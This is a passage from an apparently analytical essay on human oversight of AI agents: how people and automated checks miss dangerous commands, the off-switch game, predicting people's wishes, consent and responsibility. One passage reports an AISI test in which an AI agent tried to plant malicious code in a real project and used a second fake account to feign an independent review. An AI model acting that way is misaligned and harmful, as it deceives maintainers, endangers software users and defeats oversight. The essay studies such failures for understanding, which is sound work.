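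Two checkers' errors are independent if each is equally likely to miss a command whether or not the other misses it. If the errors had been independent here, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 16, and added 1.5 points. Instead, they caught a smaller share of those commands than of the ones the check blocked, where they caught 14.6%. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if each test were independent. A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software.

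Low attention therefore explains much of the small gain, and overlapping errors explain some of the rest. A careful reviewer who caught 80% of what the automated check missed would add 8.8 points. A second automated check avoids the attention problem but may still make some of the same errors as the first. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of this with their own AI auditors, since even models from different families may make similar errors.

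People are most likely to catch errors that software misses when they have information it lacks. The best judges knew more about the defendant, and an agent's user knows what she meant. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and she can say at once whether she did.

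The testers in the experiment had little chance to use this advantage, because they weren't working on their own projects and the commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. Developers seem to use it in practice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

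An outsider can also bring different information. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered the code and argued with him. It then used a second fake account to claim that a separate review had found the change useful. Both accounts belonged to the same agent, so the maintainer only seemed to have an independent second opinion.

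Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt himself. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help examine it. This gave him evidence that didn't depend on the accounts' claims. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and rejected it.

One success doesn't show how often people catch such attacks, particularly since unnoticed attacks go unreported. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now adding automated monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

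## Predicting what people want instead of asking them

A person overseeing an agent often helps because only she knows what she meant. An agent that could predict this would have less reason to ask her. Whether it should stop asking depends on how often its predictions are wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question disturbs her.

### How an agent estimates someone's wishes

Suppose a shopping agent has to choose between a blue dress and a black one. The shopper's last ten orders were mostly black, but perhaps the shop rarely had other colours in her size. She once told the agent that she wants to wear more colour. In a long interview about her life, she mentioned her sister's upcoming wedding, where black might be awkward. The agent may also know what similar shoppers bought for weddings. A language model can read all of this and estimate which dress she would choose.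 A developer can also fine-tune the model by adjusting its internal settings using many examples of people's choices.

Sometimes the model can find the answer in the material, and otherwise it has to infer it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who mentions being enrolled in school. A model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and so would not report having a supervisor at work.

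Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that such inference adds much. The P4 is a proposed tool that would fine-tune a language model on a patient's digital footprint to predict which treatment she would want if she could no longer say. Marchegiani argues that doctors can read her emails themselves if those reveal her wishes, and that otherwise the model falls back on what people like her tend to want, in words that sound personal. This seems too strict to me, because a model could combine hundreds of weak clues that no doctor has time to read. But the argument is a good reason for an agent to show the evidence for its guess.

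### When an agent should ask

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software should decide whether to act, ask or do nothing by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks. He tested the idea in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings, according to lecture slides by Mutlu. The designer assigns a value to each outcome, and the software weights those values by the probability that the user has a particular goal, according to Knowt's study notes on Horvitz's paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

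Suppose an assistant reads an email that may be proposing a meeting. The values below are invented.

| The assistant | She wants the meeting | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it to her calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Asks her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

With these values, the assistant should do nothing if the probability that she wants the meeting is below 29%, add it if the probability is above 89%, and ask in between. An interruption is more disruptive if she is busy with a client. If both values for asking are lowered by 0.2 to reflect this, the assistant should ask only when the probability is between 57% and 67%.

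More generally, an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption, $c$:

$$E\left[\max_a U(a)\right] - \max_a E\left[U(a)\right] > c$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person. The first term is the expected result if the agent learns the values before choosing, and the second is the expected result of its best choice now. If no answer would change what the agent does, the gain is zero and asking wastes her time.

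### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to an agent that a person can switch off. The agent is considering an action worth $U$ to that person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or veto it. Switching off and being vetoed both yield zero.

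Suppose the agent's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is positive, acting at once is worth $\mu$ on average. A person who never errs allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so deferring to her is worth

$$E[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and $\varphi$ is the height of its bell curve there. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=1$, this comes to $0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.0833$. Acting at once is worth 1, so her veto adds 0.083.

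The gain is the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is. Both fall quickly as the agent becomes more certain.

| Standard deviation | Chance of harm | Average harm, if any | Gain from a faultless veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

If one unit of value is $50, the veto is worth about $4 per action when the standard deviation is 1. When the standard deviation is 0.25, the veto is worth less than a hundredth of a cent, and almost any interruption costs more than that. An agent therefore has little reason to ask if its predictions are accurate enough and it has a reliable estimate of their accuracy.

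People also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, good actions contribute 1.0833 to the average and bad ones subtract 0.0833. Deferring beats acting only if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 1.0833 - \varepsilon\times 0.0833 > 1$$

which requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $0.0833/1.1667$, or about 7.1%. With a standard deviation of 0.25, she could afford only one mistake in about 560,000 decisions.

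In this example, most of the loss comes from refusing good actions, because good actions are more common than bad ones and each helps more than a bad one harms. A person who approves everything only adds a delay. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Someone who approved the same share of bad actions here would add only about 0.01, and would lose that gain by also refusing about 1% of the good actions.

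A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, since people usually find it easier to judge a disaster than a close call. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that she allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, deferring breaks even at $\beta = 0.5$. At that point she makes the wrong choice about 16% of the time overall, more than twice the limit for a constant error rate. She can afford this because her mistakes are mostly cheap. She misjudges 45% of actions that would gain or lose 0.1, but only 0.25% of those that would gain or lose 3.

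The game assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person. An agent built to maximise a shop's sales wouldn't have that reason to defer to her. The game also assumes that waiting does no harm, that the agent faces one decision, and that her response is its only source of further information. The person must also be able to judge the action. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

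The most demanding assumption is that the agent judges its own uncertainty well. If the true standard deviation is 1 but the agent estimates it at 0.25, it sees no benefit in asking and acts every time. It expects almost none of its actions to be harmful, but 16% are. An agent that overestimates its uncertainty keeps asking questions that aren't worth her time.

The value of a veto also depends on the shape of the distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. A normal distribution with a small standard deviation gives rare disasters almost no probability. Suppose instead that an action has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth –10. A faultless veto then adds 0.1 to the expected value, more than in the example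 with a standard deviation of 1, even though the agent is 99% sure that the action is good.

### How well simulations match individuals

Park and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of personal prediction. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. Participants also completed surveys and experiments and repeated them two weeks later. A language model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

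| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from their demographics was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while predicting them from interviews and surveys was much more accurate. Combining interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again.

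Researchers often divide a simulation's score by people's agreement with themselves, which here gives 92%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists earlier ratios of 0.83 to 0.86 for Park's simulations and 0.88 for the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so these ratios are less impressive than they sound. A simulation can also score higher than people's agreement with themselves. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a prediction of "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

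The interviews didn't help predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, participants made choices such as how much to share or contribute to a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulations were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. These games aren't much like buying headphones, but the results suggest that an agent shouldn't assume people will spend money in line with what they say about themselves.

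Tests of "digital twins", models given detailed information about a particular person, have produced weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions in the Twin-2K-500 dataset. They then compared each person's answers with their twin's across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

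By this measure the twins scored 0.748. Models that knew only demographics scored 0.746, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. On a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the models that knew only demographics. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

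Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a simulation can score well while capturing little about any individual. Suppose people rate a dress 6 out of 10 on average, and one shopper gives it 9. A model that predicts 6 for everyone is often close, but it can't explain her higher rating, which may come partly from a habit of giving high ratings and partly from her liking for this particular dress.

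In all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, the average human answer to a question predicted individuals' answers better than the language model did. That comparison slightly favours the average, which can only be calculated after other people have answered the same question. But most of what the models missed was stable. In Twin-2K-500, about 61% of the variation around the average persisted when people answered again some weeks later. Most of this lasting variation was specific to particular questions, and the model recovered only about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. If a decision is likely to recur, an agent may therefore learn more by asking once and remembering the answer than by collecting a long profile.

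Accurate averages can hide this weakness. If a researcher shuffled the twins' answers among the participants, the averages wouldn't change, but the answers would no longer reveal anything about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

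Park's better results may partly reflect a newer model, but the questions also differed. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and the interviews and other survey answers provided a lot of information on these topics. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that their profiles often didn't cover, such as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within a single dataset. The model captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions, even though differences between people were about as stable on both sets. A profile therefore seems to help when it contains something relevant to the decision, and its length seems to matter much less.

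### Votes and policy choices

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models profiles of people who had voted in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 US presidential elections. The profiles included race, age, education and political ideology. The models' predictions matched about 85% of the votes people reported. Random guessing would match half, because the study left out non-voters and third-party supporters. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because knowing someone's ideology already makes their vote much easier to guess.

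The errors also didn't always cancel out within groups. Suppose 60 of 100 voters in a group chose the Democrat, and a model predicts 86 of the 100 votes correctly. If its 14 mistakes are split evenly between the parties, it still predicts 60 Democratic votes. If it wrongly gives all 14 to the Democrat, it predicts 74. Qi and colleagues found group errors of 10 points or more. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't fix these errors, because a mistake the model makes every time is also its majority answer.

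Removing personal details from the profiles sometimes made predictions fairer. When Qi and colleagues took out education, Claude's largest error for any education group fell by 64%. But taking out race raised the average group error by more than 40%. Developers can't tell in advance which details will make predictions fairer, so they have to test them.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested whether language models could predict people's choices between specific policies. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 election, participants chose between pairs of proposals from the candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned older models on data from half of the 267 participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from demographics and ideology. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also predict choices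 between two proposals from the same candidate, which a rule based on party loyalty can't do.

### Relatives who predict treatment wishes

People have long had to predict each other's wishes in medicine. When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, either a relative or someone she has chosen, who is supposed to decide as she would have. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. The studies compared their predictions with patients' answers about imagined illnesses, because researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants.

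Shalowitz and colleagues compared how well surrogates and a simple rule based on public opinion predicted patients' choices. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of easier scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. The result shows that people who know a patient well can still be wrong about what she would choose, though accuracy alone doesn't settle whether a prediction can replace consent.

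Discussing treatment with patients beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates more accurate either. The review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites later research with a similar result. The evidence from dementia is less discouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports accuracy from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and includes two small studies in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient's views.

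A high accuracy score can also be almost meaningless when most people want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but 195 patients wanted the drug, so a rule that always predicted yes would have scored 97.5%. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

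### Where prediction fails

New situations are difficult because an agent has little relevant evidence about the person. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins tended to stick with a default option, as people often do. The twins did so in a classic experiment, which the model had probably encountered in training, but not in a newly designed one. An agent tested on familiar decisions may therefore look more reliable than it will be on unfamiliar ones. The twins also displayed perfect knowledge in tasks where real people made mistakes.

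Prediction works less well for people with unusual wishes, because the safest guess about anyone is usually what most people want. In a US survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that assumes this of everyone is wrong for every patient in the remaining quarter, even though it is right three times out of four.

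Gaps in the data can make this worse. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often say little about the preferences of marginalised patients. In Peng's study, twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people and for political moderates. The Brazilian models did better for liberals and for people with a college education. But better information can reduce these differences in accuracy. In Park's study, the difference between political groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone to 5.2 with interviews and surveys. That was no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups answered for themselves.

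Some preferences don't exist until a person has to decide. A shopper may have no opinion about linen until she holds two dresses and has to choose one. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped set a budget for AI safety. They discussed it with AI agents, let an agent represent them in a discussion, or gave their views to a single AI. They changed their views more when they took part in the discussion than when an agent represented them, and they preferred taking part.

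A prediction based on what they thought beforehand would have missed some of that change. Their new views weren't necessarily better, since the other participants were AI agents, which may simply have persuaded them. Wishes can also change without any discussion. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care.

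An agent could try to avoid these problems by estimating what would be best for the person instead of what she would choose. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using invented voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote, and as a trustee, it estimated how a policy would affect the voter in the short and long term and voted accordingly.

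The trustee moved closer to the experts on issues where they largely agree, but closer to the model's own default position on contested issues. With GPT-4o, agreement with that default rose from 63% of votes to 83% when the model gave most weight to the long term. Support for more immigration rose from 59% under the delegate approach to 92%. These were older models and no real voters took part, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction. An agent told to look after someone's interests may fill the gaps in its knowledge of that person with its own assumptions.

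### Agents that change the preferences they predict

An agent that deals with a person every day can change her wishes, though all these tests treat them as something to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why training might encourage agents to change what people want.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would hate to see them, which the system scores as –100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total for showing him conspiracy theories at $T$ steps in a row is

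$$-100 + 100(T-1)$$

This is positive whenever there are more than two steps, and reaches 800 after ten steps. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly have this objective.

Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions could have a similar effect. If a shopping agent mostly shows a woman black dresses, she will mostly buy black dresses, and its predictions will look better each month. Her purchases would be poor evidence that the agent understood her taste.

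Judging the system's actions by the person's original wishes doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and make it harder for him to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an agent whose user's preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people might reasonably object to or was so cautious that it would often require the agent to do nothing. Their examples are theoretical and don't measure how much today's agents influence anyone.

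Asking for approval is of limited help, because Bob will say yes if the agent asks him after he has become a believer. This problem doesn't arise in the off-switch game, which assumes that the value of the action is fixed before the agent moves. An agent could keep a record of what its user originally wanted and point out when a new request conflicts with it, but that wouldn't settle which wish to follow. In another of Carroll's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Even if the assistant predicted both wishes perfectly, it might not know which one should count.

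## Why a correct prediction may not replace a person's decision

Suppose an agent overcame these difficulties and always chose what the person would have chosen. Removing her would not change the decisions, so anyone who still wants her to decide needs a reason other than accuracy.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a married woman of 26 who collapses at home when her heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but lack of oxygen has damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, with no sign of awareness, and a feeding tube keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the tube feeding to continue.

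In a second version of the case, S is paralysed and still depends on the tube, but she is fully conscious and can speak. In both versions, an agent knows what she would choose.

### When S cannot speak

Substituted judgment is the rule that a surrogate should decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that this is the right thing to do). Even a perfect predictor could settle only the factual question. Some people reject the moral claim because they think the family's well-being should count too.

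Marchegiani criticises the P4, a tool that Earp and colleagues proposed for such cases. An earlier proposal would have predicted S's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this ignored her reasons, so the P4 would use her own emails and records instead.

Some critics say that even this wouldn't respect S, because a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate them either. If S had recently told her husband that she would refuse the tube, doctors would accept his report even if he had never understood why. The reply works because the husband is acting as a witness, who only has to be reliable. But being a reliable witness doesn't give someone the right to make the decision. A neighbour who overheard the same conversation could provide equally good evidence but would have no right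 to decide for S.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) largely accept this limit. They want doctors and families to treat the P4's output as one more piece of evidence and to remain responsible for the decision. Hubbard and Greenblum, whom Earp and colleagues cite, instead argue that a predictor should replace relatives if it is more accurate and less biased.

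That would follow if relatives had a role only because they know the patient well. Many patients seem to see it that way. Once they learn that relatives often guess wrong, only 21.8% still put family involvement first, according to research that Earp and colleagues cite. But for that 21.8%, replacing the husband with a perfect predictor would violate a wish about who decides. The philosopher Mainz similarly argues that S might object to the method of prediction if it involves inferring her wishes from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the P4 in advance.

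Families can also end up letting a prediction settle the decision without anyone having agreed to that. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that distressed families will find it hard to resist a definite, quantitative answer. Marchegiani therefore proposes a tool that searches S's messages for relevant remarks and quotes them with their date and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Her family could then see whether she was joking when she said she would hate to live on a tube. Fine-tuning discards that context. Even if the P4 were always right, S's parents couldn't examine its conclusion the way they could examine her words.

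### When S can speak

If S can speak, doctors should ask her. Suppose they instead rely on the agent's correct prediction that she would refuse the tube, and remove it while she is asleep. She would have chosen this, but they have still wronged her, much as a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without asking, even if the patient would have agreed. Consent is an act that permits doctors to do what they otherwise may not do, and S hasn't consented just because the agent correctly predicted that she would.

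If doctors need S's word, she can stop them whatever the agent predicts. She loses that protection if they need only the prediction, even if the prediction is correct and she would never have stopped them. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord has a key and always correctly guesses when she would let him in would still want a lock he couldn't open, because without one her privacy depends on his guesses and his goodwill.

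What counts as a correct prediction may also change when S can speak. The philosopher Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that fits her values. If S had refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, they wouldn't want doctors to withhold injections once she was unconscious. This is sensible when she can't speak. But if she is conscious and refusing an injection, a prediction based on her values contradicts what she is saying. Doctors can help her with the fear, but as long as she is competent to decide, they can't treat the agent's estimate of her values as consent.

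### The argument from legitimacy

S's relatives might take their dispute to court, and the judge might simply follow the P4. The decision would then bind people who had never agreed to use it. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with coercive public decisions of this kind. He uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. His argument has three steps:

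1. A legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever that led to more accurate verdicts. Even when citizens know that a system works well, he thinks they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every technical detail. S's parents would need to know whether the P4 relied on her emails or on her age, and be able to argue that it had misread that information.

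Danaher doubts that a right to human review, which some laws provide, would solve the problem, because a reviewer can't interpret a system that nobody can interpret, and if only experts can, power passes to them. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which may catch more tax evaders and may be less biased than officials.

One objection is that people already delegate decisions to experts they don't understand. Danaher answers that this is a compromise we should overcome if we can, and that it gets worse as the gap widens between those who control the data and everyone else. This seems too strict to me for private decisions. S can let a surgeon choose a technique she couldn't follow, and nobody thinks the choice illegitimate, because she picked the surgeon and can change her mind before the operation.

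The reply is weaker for public decisions. S's parents didn't choose the court's software, and a taxpayer can't switch to another tax office. Citizens delegate to governments through elections, but they can't hold officials to account for decisions the officials can't explain. Danaher's argument is therefore strongest when the people affected can't refuse.

### What a valid delegation needs

S could authorise her husband to make medical decisions for her, and in principle she could authorise an agent. The delegation is valid only if she knows what she is handing over and can limit it or take it back.

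To consent to an agent deciding for her, a woman needs to know which decisions it will make, what evidence it will use and how it tends to fail. She doesn't need to know how a neural network works, just as she can let her husband decide for her without knowing how his brain works. But if she believes the agent will consult her emails when it will mostly use statistics about other women, she hasn't agreed to the way it will decide.

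Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a P4 at all, what information it may use and how much weight it should have compared with their relatives' views. S might let it choose between two similar antibiotics but not decide about the feeding tube, and she might bar it from using anything she posted more than ten years ago.

While S can speak, she can revoke the delegation at any time, provided she hears about a decision before the agent carries it out. A delegation that starts when she loses consciousness needs extra protection because she can't revoke it then. She could give her husband the power to suspend it, and the hospital could ask her to renew it every few years while she is well.

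The agent can't make up for missing consent by predicting that S would have agreed to the delegation. If a predicted agreement were enough, any sufficiently accurate agent could authorise itself, and S could no longer withhold permission simply by not giving it. Earp and colleagues list several options for patients who never gave permission, from asking relatives to going ahead without consent, but don't choose among them.

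Ballantyne and Style suggest a more promising use of the P4, which is to draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. S could correct the draft and sign it. The prediction would save her some work, and her signature would make the decision hers, though not in any meaningful sense if she signed a long draft without reading it.

### Who answers for the decision

If doctors remove the tube because the P4 predicted that S would refuse it, her parents are entitled to an explanation even if the prediction was right.

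Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people can be responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns down her house while using a candle normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

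A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In Matthias's example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

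He doesn't think a human checker would solve the problem. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system.

The responsibility gap seems smaller than Matthias suggests, because people can be responsible for choosing an unpredictable method. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. A hospital that lets a P4 decide about feeding tubes is also responsible for that policy, even if nobody could have foreseen what the P4 would predict for S. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a learning machine without proper warnings.

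A gap remains when harm follows even though everyone took reasonable care. Society already spreads the cost of some accidents through insurance and taxes, but S's parents wouldn't learn from an insurance payment why the doctors removed the tube.

The hospital might try to close the gap by making a doctor sign off on every prediction. If the doctor has two minutes and can't see the evidence, the parents have someone to blame, but the doctor has no real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

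Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at a phone, so she may share some of the blame, but she hadn't designed a job that required her to watch a mostly reliable car and take over in an instant.

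Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its screen showed that it hadn't delivered the dose, and reporters blamed the computer. Elish studied public perceptions rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Her comparison suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when they seem to have had a chance to prevent the accident, and clicking "allow" on an approval prompt creates that impression.

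### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but intend them to apply more widely.

The tracking condition requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and that it would have responded differently if these had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

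A P4 could be right about S without responding to her wishes. Suppose it predicts that every woman of her age with her injury would refuse the tube, and S happens to be one who would. To test this, engineers could replace her emails with ones in which she says she would want to live at any cost. If the prediction stays the same, the P4 wasn't responding to her wishes. So an agent that has matched a person's choices so far may still not be under her control.

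The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. Engineers may know that the P4 relies on population patterns when it has little data about a patient, but assume that the doctors are responsible. The doctors may accept responsibility, but believe that the P4's predictions draw on detailed information about S. In that case nobody meets the condition, even if a doctor signs every form.

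Neither condition requires a person to approve each action just before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone can control a system from a distance, and that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't control it. Designers can also make control easier by simplifying the setting, for example with separate lanes for self-driving cars. Similarly, a hospital could use the P4 only for patients who had answered detailed questions about tube feeding.

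The two conditions don't determine whose reasons should count. A system that responded faithfully to a hospital's wish to free up beds could meet both if the hospital were the relevant decision-maker. Meaningful control by somebody therefore can't replace S's consent.

### From the radio to the feeding tube

Suppose the agent also chooses the radio station in S's room.

| Argument | Radio station | Feeding tube |
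|---|---|---|
| Consent | S can hand over the choice and take it back at any time | Doctors must ask S if she can answer |
| Legitimacy | The state has no part in the choice | If a court decides, the family needs reasons and a hearing |
| Responsibility | A nurse can apologise and change the station | Someone must be able to explain the decision and accept blame |
| Tracking and tracing | A few bad guesses do little harm | Someone must check that the agent responds to S's own wishes, and understand its limits |

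None of these arguments requires S to approve each song, but small choices add up. If an agent correctly picked her music, meals, clothes and visiting hours, she would have no part in arranging her days. She might be relieved, or she might miss choosing. People who stop making decisions may also lose bargaining power as a group, even if each decision made for them suits them. These are reasons to let S take back any of the choices, but not to make her confirm every one.

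In the feeding tube case, most of the arguments also support having someone control the delegation. That person would set its limits, understand the system, hear objections and be able to stop it. Elish's argument is a reason not to add a signature to every action if the person signing can't change anything.

Consent is the exception. If S can speak, doctors need her agreement to this particular act, even if she gave an instruction as recently as last week. She needs a chance to change her mind before the agent does something irreversible, because revoking the delegation afterward would be useless.

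S might find the choice unbearable and ask the agent, or her husband, to make it without telling her. Forcing her to decide would then go against her wishes too. But her doctors could still ask her, before anyone touched the tube, whether she wanted someone else to decide.

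## Competitive pressure to remove people from decisions

A hospital loses only a few minutes by asking S what she wants, but a company that stops to ask a person before each decision may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Companies can therefore end up removing people from decisions even when almost everyone involved, including the companies, would rather keep them.

### Two shops that drop human review

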